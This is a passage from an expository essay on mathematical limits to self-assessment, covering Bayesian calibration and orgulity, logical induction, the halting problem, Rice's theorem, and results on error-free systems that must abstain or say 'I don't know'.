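This strategy requires no knowledge of weather, so a system can have a proven guarantee of long-run calibration on a subject it knows nothing about. The system can certify its own calibration, but that calibration has little to do with competence. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that where it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is as well calibrated as one who is certain and right every day, although the average squared error is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second.

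Stricter tests do not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a finite number of days and very probably pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An ignorant forecaster who knows how such a test works can pass it with the same probability by randomising forecasts. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests. Discrimination is harder to fake. On a sequence of fair coin flips, for example, no strategy can reliably give heads a higher probability on the flips that land heads than on those that land tails.

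### Must a Bayesian be overconfident?

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), turned Dawid's discomfort into an objection to Bayesianism as an account of rationality. Suppose an agent sees an endless binary sequence one digit at a time and must judge whether it is the expansion of a rational number, meaning that it eventually repeats. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with both answers. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever finite data it has seen, further digits could still push its probability for "rational" above one half or below it. An opponent can then choose digits that push the probability above one half, then below it, and so on forever, so that the agent never settles on an answer.

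Belot argues that such failures are typical, in a sense borrowed from topology. Two players take turns adding a block of digits, of any length, to a growing sequence. A property is typical if the second player can always make sure that the infinite sequence has it. Here the second player can, on each turn, add a block that pushes the agent's probability up and then down, so endless indecision is typical. Yet the agent must give it probability zero, by a theorem closely related to Dawid's. Every open-minded method fails on such problems, so Belot criticises Bayesians only for having to be certain that they will succeed.

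Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that topology is a poor guide to what to expect. In a topologically typical infinite sequence of coin flips, the proportion of heads swings forever between values near 0 and values near 1. Anyone who gave every topologically untypical set probability zero would have to be certain of this, and no evidence would change their mind. Nielsen and Stewart answer in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot only needs modesty to be permissible, whereas Cisewski and colleagues argue against its being compulsory.

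Nielsen and Stewart then defend a different reply, which Elga (2015) introduced in *Bayesian humility*. It gives up countable additivity, the axiom that, for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this axiom, an agent may give a positive probability to never reaching the truth. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears for learning from a large but finite number of observations. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, keeps the standard axioms and examines how common the conflict is. For several natural classes of problems, success is typical in Belot's sense too, but every sufficiently complex class contains problems on which failure is typical.

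Belot accepts that changing the axioms can meet his original challenge. In *Edenic Orgulity* (2023) he offers a new version that hardly relies on topology. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias forever and offers two games, each with a small prize for winning and a terrible penalty for losing. In the first, the player's estimates must converge on the long-run frequency of heads, and a player who keeps reporting the proportion of heads so far has no chance of losing, whatever the bias. In the second, the player must eventually settle on whether that frequency is a rational number, and no strategy is safe for every bias. A cautious person might well play only the first game, but a standard Bayesian is certain of winning both and so plays both.

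The example exposes a weakness, because the agent's confidence in its eventual success does not depend on how hard the problem is. Huttegger's reply is a good one for any system with a finite life, and Belot himself sees no special problem for practical statisticians. But a system would be just as certain of its long-run calibration if its forecasts were bad, so its certainty is not evidence that it is calibrated. Dawid's advice to check forecasts against outcomes, and to revise them if they fail, still applies.

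### Uncertainty about mathematics

The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a coherent Bayesian forecaster can be uncertain about the weather but not about any theorem or the output of any program that finishes running. A real system has to compute a distant digit of π before it can be certain of it, and it may be unable to predict its own answer to a hard question. Some of the uncertainty in self-assessment is of this kind.

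In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász studied an agent whose language includes a symbol P for the agent's own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which rests on a version of the liar paradox. Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability and proved that an agent can satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

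if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P("φ") < *b*) = 1.

In words, an agent that gives φ a probability strictly between 60% and 70% is certain that it does so.

Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "the agent gives G a probability below one half". If the agent gave G a probability above one half, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore that G was false, so its probability for G would be 0. If it gave G a probability below one half, it would be certain that G was true, so the probability would be 1. The only consistent value is exactly one half. The agent is then certain that its probability for G lies within any given range around one half, such as 0.499 to 0.501, but is not certain on which side of one half it lies. The agent avoids a contradiction because it knows its own probabilities to any desired precision but not exactly.

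The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out, shows that suitable probabilities exist without showing how to compute them. An agent that satisfies the reflection principle has a form of self-knowledge, but the principle describes the agent from outside. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents a proof that such an agent must assign zero probability to the combined claim that its probabilities are coherent and that they obey a version of the principle stated in its own language.

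### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) presents a method that a computer can in principle carry out. It treats the system's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements, and the system sets new prices.

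A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. It exploits the market if, counting only outcomes the theorem prover has not yet ruled out, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that "efficiently computable" can mean computable in time polynomial in the number of days.

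Suppose that each day the system has to price the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the digits are too distant to calculate in time. If no efficient method can find a pattern in these digits, about a tenth of the claims will be true. If the system kept charging 15 cents a share, a trader could grow rich by selling them, so the criterion requires the prices to approach 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The construction combines all efficient traders into a single "supertrader", adding more each day, and searches for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain.

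Their calibration theorem concerns any efficiently generated series of sentences that the theorem prover will eventually prove or disprove. If the system assigns a probability of about 70% to infinitely many sentences in the series, the running proportion of those sentences that are true returns to about 70% again and again, although it may drift away in between. A stronger theorem shows that the average error goes to zero if feedback arrives promptly enough.

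The self-trust theorem covers the system's own later opinions. Roughly, for a sentence φ and a later day *m*, the system's probabilities on day *n* come to satisfy

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > *p*) ≥ *p*, approximately.

If the system supposes that it will give φ a probability above 90% next year, then under that supposition it gives φ at least about 90% today. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying shares in φ today, with a refund if next year's price is not above 90 cents, and selling them next year if it is. The system can therefore defer to later calculations whose results it cannot predict, unlike the dam controller that was limited to proofs.

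This trust is compatible with Löb's theorem because the system never concludes that whatever it proves is true. If the theorem prover works in Peano arithmetic (PA) and PA is consistent, the probability the system assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The system still becomes nearly certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, even if that length grows very fast from day to day.

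All these guarantees concern the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion places no constraint on the first million days. A trader that would expose a particular error may join the supertrader very late, and the theorems give no usable bound on when the error will disappear. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on any serious problem, since it simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by brute-force search. Its existence proves that self-trust and uncertainty about mathematics are compatible, but nobody could use it to decide whether to believe a particular answer.

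### Estimates that later arguments can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose a heuristic estimator, which would take a claim and a set of arguments and always return a best guess. It would revise that guess as it received more arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, accepts a claim, rejects it or returns no verdict. The estimator's basic rule would be to treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them.

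Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, roughly one number in ten is prime. If *x* and *x* + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one such pair in a hundred would be twin primes, so there should be about one between 10,000 and 10,100. But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime, which raises the estimate. For large numbers, all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%. The same method fails for *x* and *x* + 1, because one of the two is always even. Until someone notices this, the method assigns probability 1 to the false claim that both numbers are prime in infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities do not include the chance that a new argument will overturn them.

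Some researchers hope that this openness to revision would let an estimator trust itself without running into Löb's theorem. That theorem applies to a system that moves from "I have a proof of A" to A, a step that no later argument can undo. An estimator could treat "my estimate for A is 90%" as a reason to give A about 90%, and drop that reason when a better argument appeared. But this is an analogy, and making it a theorem would require a precise definition of the estimator. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments. The list does not include an estimator's trust in its own estimates, and they knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also expect even a good estimator to sometimes move further from the truth after receiving a valid argument.

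## Can a program decide whether programs, itself included, will behave correctly?

Someone about to run a program usually wants definite answers to questions such as whether it will finish or whether it will ever delete the wrong file, rather than best guesses that a later argument may overturn. A program is a finite text, so another program can read it and look for the answers, and a program can also examine its own text. Computability theory limits how many such questions a single method can answer correctly.

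### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine from a program's text and input which it will do. The argument that no program can solve this problem goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work, although the name dates from the 1950s.

Suppose a program H always finishes and outputs either "halts" or "runs forever" for any program and input. A second program, D, can then take the text of any program P and use H to predict what P will do with its own text as input. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong. The same construction works for any H that always gives a verdict, so every such program is wrong in at least one case.

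We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. The hard case is a program that is still running, because no amount of waiting can show that it will never stop.

The theorem rules out a single method that can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. It does not identify a particular program on which every method fails, and it still allows proofs that particular programs finish. For instance, the T2 Temporal Prover can automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish.

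How often a method must fail depends on how one counts programs. In one simple model of a computer, almost all randomly chosen programs soon run off the end of the memory tape and crash, so a trivial method is right about nearly all of them. If programs are instead listed so that every computable function has a fixed share of the list, every method gives a wrong answer or none on at least some fixed fraction of programs, however long the programs get. Neither set of programs resembles the software people write.

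### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to program behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A semantic property depends only on what a program does, such as outputting the square of its input. Containing a loop is not semantic, because it is a property of the program's text. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

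Suppose a program Q could always decide whether a program squares numbers. To find out whether a program P halts on input I, we can write a new program R that takes a number *n*, runs P on I, ignores the result and outputs *n*². R squares numbers if P halts on I, and never outputs anything if P runs forever. Q's answer for R would therefore show whether P halts on I. Since no method can determine this for every P and I, Q cannot exist. The same construction works for programs that calculate a payroll or sort a list.

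Programmers avoid the theorem's limit by not trying to judge every program. They write in restricted languages that exclude certain errors, attach a proof of correctness to the code, or use a checker that rejects some good programs but never accepts a bad one. Such a checker is error-free in the sense of the first section because it abstains when it cannot verify a program.

But no general method can recognise which checkers are error-free. For any program P and input I, we can build a checker that outputs "halts" for this one pair and abstains on everything else. This checker is error-free exactly when P halts on I, so a method that could always recognise error-free checkers would solve the halting problem. Any reason to trust a checker therefore has to be specific to that checker, such as a proof about its design.

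### A program that an error-free system cannot certify

Panigrahy and Sharan ask what follows when people trust an error-free system. Their system A reads a program and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". A program is well-behaved if it finishes on every input. They call A "accurate" if it makes no errors, and people trust A if they assume it is accurate. That trust may rest on a proof, a track record or both. A has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each instance for which a human has a provably correct solution.

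System A lacks human-level reasoning if there is even one instance that a person can prove and A can never solve. The main theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

The argument is simplest if A makes no random choices and always finishes. Consider a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved", and otherwise stops. Either verdict from A would be wrong, so an error-free A has to abstain. The program then stops, so it is well-behaved.

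In this simple case, nobody needs to trust A to conclude that the program stops, because anyone can run A on the program and see it abstain. The exception is A itself, because its run would have to contain a complete copy of that same run.

The general proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes never finish. Waiting for such a system's verdict might take forever, so Panigrahy and Sharan use execution traces instead. A trace is a step-by-step record of one run, including any random choices. Their Gödel_program takes as input a program P and a text T, and works as follows:

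1. Check whether T is a valid trace of A evaluating P. If not, return 0.
2. If the trace does not end with the verdict "well-behaved", return 0.
3. If it does, run P on the pair (P, T) and return the word "Not" followed by P's output.

Checking a trace always finishes, because the trace is finite and each step either follows A's rules or breaks them. Only step 3 could run forever, and the program reaches it only if A can output "well-behaved" for P. In that case, if A is error-free, P finishes on every input, including the pair (P, T), so step 3 finishes too. This proves that if A is error-free, Gödel_program is well-behaved.

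Now suppose that A could output "well-behaved" for Gödel_program, and let T* be the trace of a run in which it does. If Gödel_program is given its own text and T* as input, step 3 runs it on the same input again, because T* is valid and ends with the required verdict. Its output would have to be "Not" followed by that same output, and no finite text has this form. The program calls itself forever, so it is not well-behaved and A's verdict was wrong.

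An error-free A can never output "well-behaved" here, even by chance. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A has to abstain or run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan word one step of their proof as if no system could output "well-behaved" here, but that step needs the assumption that A is error-free. A system that makes errors can output "well-behaved" and be wrong. Apart from that assumption, the construction applies to anything that runs as a program, including a language model.

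### Time limits and harmful behaviour

One can always decide whether a program halts within a fixed number of steps, T, by running it for T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan show that on some programs an error-free system, A, cannot do much better than this. They construct a program that calls A to determine whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If A answers that it will not, the program stops at once. Otherwise it loops forever.

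Suppose A takes T′ steps to answer "does not halt within the limit". The program then stops after T′ + *c* steps, where *c* is a small fixed number of extra steps. If T′ + *c* is no more than T, the answer was false. An error-free A that runs for at most T − *c* steps must therefore output "don't know". If T is a billion and *c* is 100, A must run for more than 999,999,900 steps before it can give the correct answer.

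A person who assumes that A is error-free can prove in a few lines that the program does not halt within T steps, and the proof gets no longer as T grows. The program can halt only if A asserts that it will not halt within T steps. If it did halt within T steps, that assertion would be false, which contradicts the assumption that A is error-free.

The same result holds for finding paths in a network. The points of the network are the program's possible states, the links are single steps of computation, and the question is whether a path leads from the start to a halting state. Without a time limit, a similar translation gives a planning problem in which a person can prove that no plan reaches the goal but A cannot. These examples are self-referring programs in another notation, so they do not imply that an error-free system has trouble with road maps or delivery schedules, which do not contain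 a copy of the system.

Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the argument to every property that Rice's theorem covers. Suppose A checks whether programs are harmless, meaning they never enter certain forbidden states, such as one in which a patient record is deleted. A program can run A on its own text, delete a record if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise do nothing. An error-free A cannot output "harmless", so the program deletes nothing and is in fact harmless. This version requires that A always finishes and that running A does not itself delete records.

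### Calibration for each program

Never making an error is a strict requirement, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system A that is only roughly calibrated. If A outputs "halts" with some probability *p* above zero, the program's true probability of halting must lie within 0.25 of *p*. The same applies to "does not halt". If A always abstains on a program, the requirement does not apply. They prove that for any such A that always finishes, some program halts with probability at least 0.99 although A abstains on it with probability 1.

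The program repeatedly runs A on the program's own text to test whether A outputs "halts" more than half of the time. It uses a standard procedure for comparing two slot machines, treating A as one machine and a fair coin as the other. If A's rate of "halts" differs from one half, the procedure has at most a 1% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion. The program loops forever if the procedure concludes that A's rate is above one half, and stops if it concludes that the rate is below.

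- If *p* is above 0.5, the program halts with probability at most 0.01.
- If *p* is exactly 0.5, the comparison usually never ends, and the program halts with probability at most 0.1.
- If *p* is below 0.5 but above zero, the program halts with probability at least 0.99.

In each case the gap is more than 0.25, which violates the definition. That leaves only the case where A never outputs "halts", and the program then halts with probability at least 0.99.

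The proof shows that A never gives the right answer and abstains on at least 74% of runs. It does not show that A always abstains. A could output "does not halt" on a quarter of its runs and still be within the tolerance, because the true probability of not halting is between 0 and 0.01.

Calibration also has an unusual meaning here. It refers to how often A gives each answer when run repeatedly on one program, not to a confidence that A states. It must also hold for every program separately, whereas calibration in the usual sense is a property of groups of cases. Suppose that seven of ten programs halt, and that none of the ten involves randomness. A system that gives each program a 70% chance of halting is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. But a system that outputs "halts" on 70% of its runs for each program violates the new definition for all ten, because each program's true probability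 of halting is either 0 or 1. The theorem does not rule out ordinary calibration, because a few programs written to contradict a system barely affect its average over a large group.

### Does the person know something the system does not?

The proof that Gödel_program is well-behaved assumes that A is error-free. Without that assumption, it proves only that if A is error-free, then Gödel_program is well-behaved. A could prove this conditional too, since the argument is short and uses only A's code. But A could not then assume that it is error-free and output that Gödel_program is well-behaved, because doing so would make the assumption false. By Löb's theorem, a formal proof system is in the same position.

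The person can assume the premise, but it may be false. If A has a bug and outputs "well-behaved" for Gödel_program, a person who trusts A will "prove" that Gödel_program always finishes, although it runs forever on one input. Panigrahy and Sharan count the person's argument as a provably correct solution because they treat trust as given, wherever it comes from. Their theorem is valid under these definitions. In practice, though, trust usually rests on a track record, and a million correct verdicts are evidence only that A rarely errs, which is not enough for the proof.

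The definitions also imply that an error-free system that nobody trusts might qualify as having human-level reasoning, then stop qualifying when somebody begins to trust it, even though the system has not changed. Trusting the system gives the person an extra assumption to reason from, so the system's ability relative to the person's falls.

A second system, B, that assumes A is error-free can certify Gödel_program as easily as a person can. But A cannot use B's verdict. If A repeated it, the trace of that run would be an input on which Gödel_program never finishes, and both systems would be wrong. So A could be given the correct answer and still be unable to output it without error.

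A similar program shows that people face this limit too. Imagine a program that displays the question "Will this program stop?" and waits for Alice to press a key. It loops forever if she presses "yes" and stops if she presses "no" or "don't know". If Alice never errs, she has to press "don't know". Her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can predict that the program will stop once she has pressed a key. If a program could reproduce Alice's reasoning exactly, the full construction with traces would apply to her as well. Bob could then prove something that Alice could not correctly assert, so she would fall short of "human-level reasoning". The theorem concerns the difference between what a reasoner can correctly assert and what those who trust it can prove, whether the reasoner is a machine or a person.

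Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and prone to error, and they do not claim that people reason better than machines in general. They contrast their result with an argument by the philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989). Lucas and Penrose held that for any machine that proves theorems, a human can see that some statement is true even though the machine cannot prove it, and concluded that no machine can match the human mind. The usual objection, which goes back to Turing, is that the statement is certain to be true only if the machine's reasoning is sound, and that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan supply the premise that Lucas and Penrose needed by explicitly assuming trust. The resulting theorem is correct, but it no longer supports Lucas and Penrose's conclusion about minds.

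### Worst cases and improved systems

Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that an error-free system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They defend its importance by comparing it to Gödel's and Turing's theorems, which also concerned worst cases but still showed the limits of mathematics and computation. They add, more speculatively, that once AI systems have general-purpose capabilities, it may not be implausible for a program to call the system judging it.

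This seems right, since a company might well use one model both to review code and to run inside it. But a call to A causes a problem only if the program also acts against A's verdict, which ordinary software has no reason to do. An attacker might write such a program, but an error-free system would lose little by abstaining on it.

They also compare Gödel_program to a chess position that human players can easily solve, and argue that a system that failed on such positions would lack something people have. The comparison is weak, because the difficulty of a chess position does not depend on which system is trying to solve it. Gödel_program is hard for A because its author built it from A's own code, and a different system of similar ability could solve it.

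An improved system A′ can have the answer for A's Gödel_program built in, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that one can then write a new Gödel_program for A′, and so on for every later system. Even a hypothetical device that answered every halting question about ordinary programs would not end this sequence, because a machine equipped with it could not decide halting for all machines equipped in the same way. Each improved system does solve the problem that the previous one could not, so the argument does not identify a program that every later system will fail on.

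### Can an agent certify its own general intelligence?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies Rice's theorem to a broader property, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, so Majumdar proposes one relative to a set of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computation, memory, time and other resources. To qualify, an agent must succeed on most tasks, adapt quickly, transfer what it learns, combine skills and cope with small changes in a task. It must also pursue goals autonomously, benefit from tools, state calibrated confidence and keep to constraints.

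Whether an agent meets these conditions depends only on its behaviour, and Majumdar assumes that some agents meet them and others do not. Majumdar argues from Rice's theorem that no computable procedure can correctly decide for every agent whether it is an AGI, and adds as a corollary that no agent can contain such a procedure. Majumdar concludes that an agent with finite resources cannot certify its own general intelligence, and that plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they depend on such certification.

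The conclusion goes further than the corollary, which rules out a single procedure that is right about all agents. An agent certifying itself has to be right only about itself. For any particular agent, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", and a program that always prints that answer is correct for that agent. Printing the answer provides no evidence for it, but undecidability does not rule out better-supported verdicts on individual agents.

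The corollary also requires a verdict in every case. An agent that approves only the successors it can verify, and rejects the rest, would not contradict Rice's theorem. It might reject some good successors, which would slow its improvement but not make the plan incoherent. Such an agent may still face the Löbian obstacle, but that is a separate problem with different assumptions.

Majumdar adds a version in terms of proof: no sound formal theory has a formula that it proves for exactly those agents that are AGIs. The argument is that one could otherwise decide whether an agent is an AGI by searching for a proof of the formula and a proof of its negation. But the theory need not prove the negation when an agent is not an AGI, so the search might never end. For example, if Peano arithmetic is sound, it proves "this program halts" for exactly the programs that halt, yet halting is undecidable.

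A more basic difficulty is that the agent is limited to N steps, whereas Rice's theorem concerns all programs, with no limit on how long they run. The theorem's proof needs a program that first runs an arbitrary program P and only then does its own job. If P doesn't finish within N steps, the agent runs out of steps and fails, and anyone can check whether this will happen by running P for N steps. Majumdar shows that every agent computes some function, but applying Rice's theorem requires the reverse, that agents of the permitted kind can compute every computable function.

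In a simple case, a fixed budget makes the property decidable. Suppose an agent has at most N steps and receives its observations as a string of 0s and 1s. It can read at most N symbols, so only finitely many patterns of behaviour are possible. A certifier could run the agent on every possible string, with every possible outcome of its random choices, and look up in a finite table whether the resulting pattern meets the definition. This would take far too much computation in practice, because even with N = 1,000 the number of strings has 302 digits.

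Majumdar proposes holding the certifier to a budget too, but the proof does not use this restriction. A different argument, close to the time-bounded result of Panigrahy and Sharan, would use it. If a certifier always gives a verdict, one can build an agent that runs it on the agent's own text. If the verdict is "AGI", the agent performs badly on every task, and otherwise it performs well enough to qualify. The certifier is wrong about this agent, provided that the agent's budget covers both running the certifier and performing competently. The argument does not apply to a certifier that needs far more computation than the agents it judges, because no agent can run it within its budget.

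## Can a system that is never wrong know when to say "I don't know"?

An error-free system must abstain on some questions about programs that contain its own code. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a problem that looks like school arithmetic. They also ask how a system could recognise when it should abstain.

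Consistent reasoning is the ability to answer a question correctly however it is worded. If John is 178 cm tall and Lisa is 179 cm, a person will say Lisa is taller whichever name the question mentions first. The paradox is that, for certain collections of problems, a program can correctly answer one wording of every problem, but no program that always answers can be correct on all the wordings.

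### A choice between two treatments

A patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments in the shortest possible total time. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the best plan is to use only the second, for 2 seconds. The first alone would take 10 seconds, and any mixture would take between 2 and 10. If both rates are 1/2, every split is optimal because each takes 2 seconds.

This is easy when the question gives the rates as fractions. It becomes difficult when the question gives each rate as a program that prints increasingly accurate approximations, within 1/2^*n* of the true rate for each whole number *n*. One program might print 1/2 every time, and another might print 1/2 − 1/10^*n*. Both describe the rate 1/2, so swapping one for the other changes the wording of the question but not the problem.

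The obvious method is to compare the two printed numbers for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each may be off by up to 1/2^*n*, so once they differ by more than twice that, the larger number must belong to the faster treatment. If the programs for 1/10 and 1/2 print the exact rates, the method stops at *n* = 3, because the gap of 0.4 then exceeds 0.25. If the rates are equal, it never stops. It can't declare them equal at any *n* either, because a smaller difference might show up at a later *n*.

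A cleverer method might study the code of the two programs as well as their output. Bastounis and colleagues show with a diagonal argument that this does not help. Their formal version uses a dose of 0.2, which takes 0.4 seconds at a rate of 1/2, and it accepts any plan within 0.1 of an optimal one. Take any system that always answers, and write a question in which the two rate programs contain the system's own code. To print their *n*th approximations, the programs do the following:

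1. Run the system on this same question for *n* steps.
2. If it has not answered yet, print 1/2 for both rates.
3. If it answered at step *t* and chose only the second treatment (to within 0.1), print 1/2 for the first rate and 1/2 − 1/4^*t* for the second.
4. If it answered at step *t* with any other plan, print 1/2 − 1/4^*t* for the first rate and 1/2 for the second.

The numbers printed before step *t* are off by at most 1/4^*t*, which is still accurate enough, so the programs describe two definite rates. The system's plan is wrong because the first treatment is slightly faster if the system chose the second, and the second is slightly faster if it chose the first or a mixture.

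If the system never answers, both rates are exactly 1/2 and any split would have been correct. An onlooker who knows that the system will stay silent can answer correctly, but the system can't. The same is true of the question "Will you answer 'no' to this question?"

### One wording or all of them

The paradox has five parts. Part I is that, for any choice of one wording per problem in the collection, there is a specialist program that answers every chosen wording correctly. On any other wording, it either answers correctly or runs forever. The program compares approximations, except that it has the chosen wording of the equal-rates problem stored in memory and recommends the first treatment when it receives exactly that text.

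This is less impressive than it sounds, because only the equal-rates problem is hard and the specialist solves it by recognising a stored text. The proof shows that a suitable program exists for every choice of wordings, but gives no general way to find which text the program should store.

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen (2022) found a similar gap between existence and construction in neural networks. According to a University of Cambridge news release, they showed that for some problems, stable and accurate networks exist that no algorithm can produce. Adding computing power or training data does not help, nor does making the data more accurate. An algorithm can find such a network only in specific cases. The theorem, as described there, concerns whether a good network can be built. It does not show that an existing network must be bad at judging its own answers, although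 the release presents it as a reason why AI systems fail to notice their own mistakes.

The diagonal argument produces the failure in Part II. Every program that always answers is wrong on infinitely many wordings. If a program were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the corrected program would contradict the theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues also calculate that a failing question can be written in the programming language MATLAB with the system's own code plus about 3,300 characters. Another 12 characters are enough to write a trillion different failing questions.

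Consistency matters less here than the paradox's name suggests. Under the formal definition, a consistent system that is right about one wording of a problem is right about every wording. If it is right about one wording of each problem, it is therefore right about everything, which Part II rules out for any system, whatever its aims.

A system can answer two equivalent wordings of a question correctly without recognising that they are equivalent. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a question in which the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times *a*, where a program prints the digits of *a*. The answer is zero whatever *a* is. They prove that no program can always work out which problem a wording expresses, even when given a correct answer to that problem.

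### Checking and explaining the answers

Part III concerns a second program that checks the system's answers. Any checker that always gives a verdict is wrong on infinitely many questions, even if it is given a correct answer each time. A correct answer is not enough because the equal-rates problem can have more than one. Suppose the system recommends the first treatment, and the checker is given the second as a correct choice. The system is also right if the rates are equal but wrong if the second rate is higher, so the checker still has to find out whether the rates are equal.

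Letting the checker make random choices does not help, because Bastounis and colleagues prove that no randomised checker gives the right verdict with probability above 1/2 on every question. If one did, a program without randomness could run the checker on every possible sequence of one coin flip, then of two, then of three, until a single verdict accounted for more than half of the total probability. That verdict would have to be right, so the program would be a perfect checker, which the first half of Part III rules out. In MATLAB, converting a randomised checker this way adds at most 1,800 characters to its code.

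The theorem does not support the conclusion that a checker either knows with certainty or can do no better than a coin flip, so that an AI cannot be "almost sure". It allows a checker that is right every time on nearly all the questions people ask and wrong every time on the rest. The probability in the theorem also describes repeated runs on one question, as in Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem about calibration for each program, so a system can still be calibrated in the usual sense, across many questions.

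In Part IV, Bastounis and colleagues define an explanation as a proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. They assume that if ZFC proves that a program halts, the program does halt. They then construct one wording of each problem and a program that answers all of these wordings correctly, although ZFC can neither prove nor disprove the correctness of one of its answers.

The two rates are equal in that wording, but ZFC can neither prove nor disprove this. Such a wording must exist, because otherwise a program could compare the approximations while searching for a proof that the rates are equal, and one of the two searches would always succeed. The program in Part IV recommends 0.2 seconds of each treatment, which is correct only if the rates are equal. It gives this answer because its designer stored the answer with the text. The program has no reasoning that it cannot put into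 words, so Part IV is weak evidence about why real AI systems explain themselves badly.

### Trying for a set time and then giving up

Part V gives the positive result that an error-free system can take a question and a time limit and, by the end of that time, either give a correct answer with a proof or output "I don't know". The system compares approximations as before and stops when time runs out. The table shows its output for three pairs of rates, assuming that the programs print the exact rates each time and that the time limit is counted in approximations.

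| Rates | Limit of 2 | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 and 1/2 | "I don't know" | Second treatment | Second treatment |
| 1/2 − 1/1024 and 1/2 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Second treatment |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

If the rates differ even slightly, the system will detect the difference given a long enough limit. If they are equal, it abstains however long the limit is, even though any split would be correct.

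Bastounis and colleagues describe this behaviour with an "I don't know" function. For a given error-free system, the function is 1 for questions the system answers given enough time, and 0 for those on which it abstains however long it runs. In the table, the function is 1 for the first two pairs of rates and 0 for the third.

This function belongs to Σ1 (sigma-one), the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can always confirm a "yes" in finite time but may never be able to confirm a "no". More precisely, the program makes guesses that may change from 0 to 1 but never back, and that eventually settle on the right value. The halting problem has the same one-sided form.

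Σ1 also determines which patterns of abstention are possible. Suppose a designer divides a collection of questions into those a system should eventually answer and those on which it should always abstain. An error-free system with a time limit can follow this division if and only if the division is in Σ1 and some program can correctly answer every question in the first group.

Suppose an error-free system had no time limit, answered whenever the rates differed, and output "I don't know" only when they were equal. A programmer could replace each "I don't know" with "first treatment", which is correct when the rates are equal, and the new program would always answer and always be right. Part II rules out such a program. An error-free system that can answer every question with unequal rates, given enough time, must therefore try for a set time and then give up.

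A designer can still fix the limit in advance, but the system will then abstain on some questions it could have answered. With a limit of 20 approximations, the system in the table would abstain on rates that differ by a millionth. Either way, its "I don't know" means only that it has not found an answer yet. It can tell when it has found one, but on this collection it has no general way to tell that it never will.

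Bastounis and colleagues argue that chatbots will not be trustworthy until they implicitly compute an "I don't know" function. But every error-free system has such a function by definition, even one that always abstains, so designers cannot use this requirement to decide what to build. Their practical suggestion is more useful. A chatbot could pass dosage questions to the program from Part V when the user's prompt marks them as such, and its designers could add further error-free programs for other subjects. The chatbot would then be error-free on the marked questions, but not on the rest.

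### How far the result reaches

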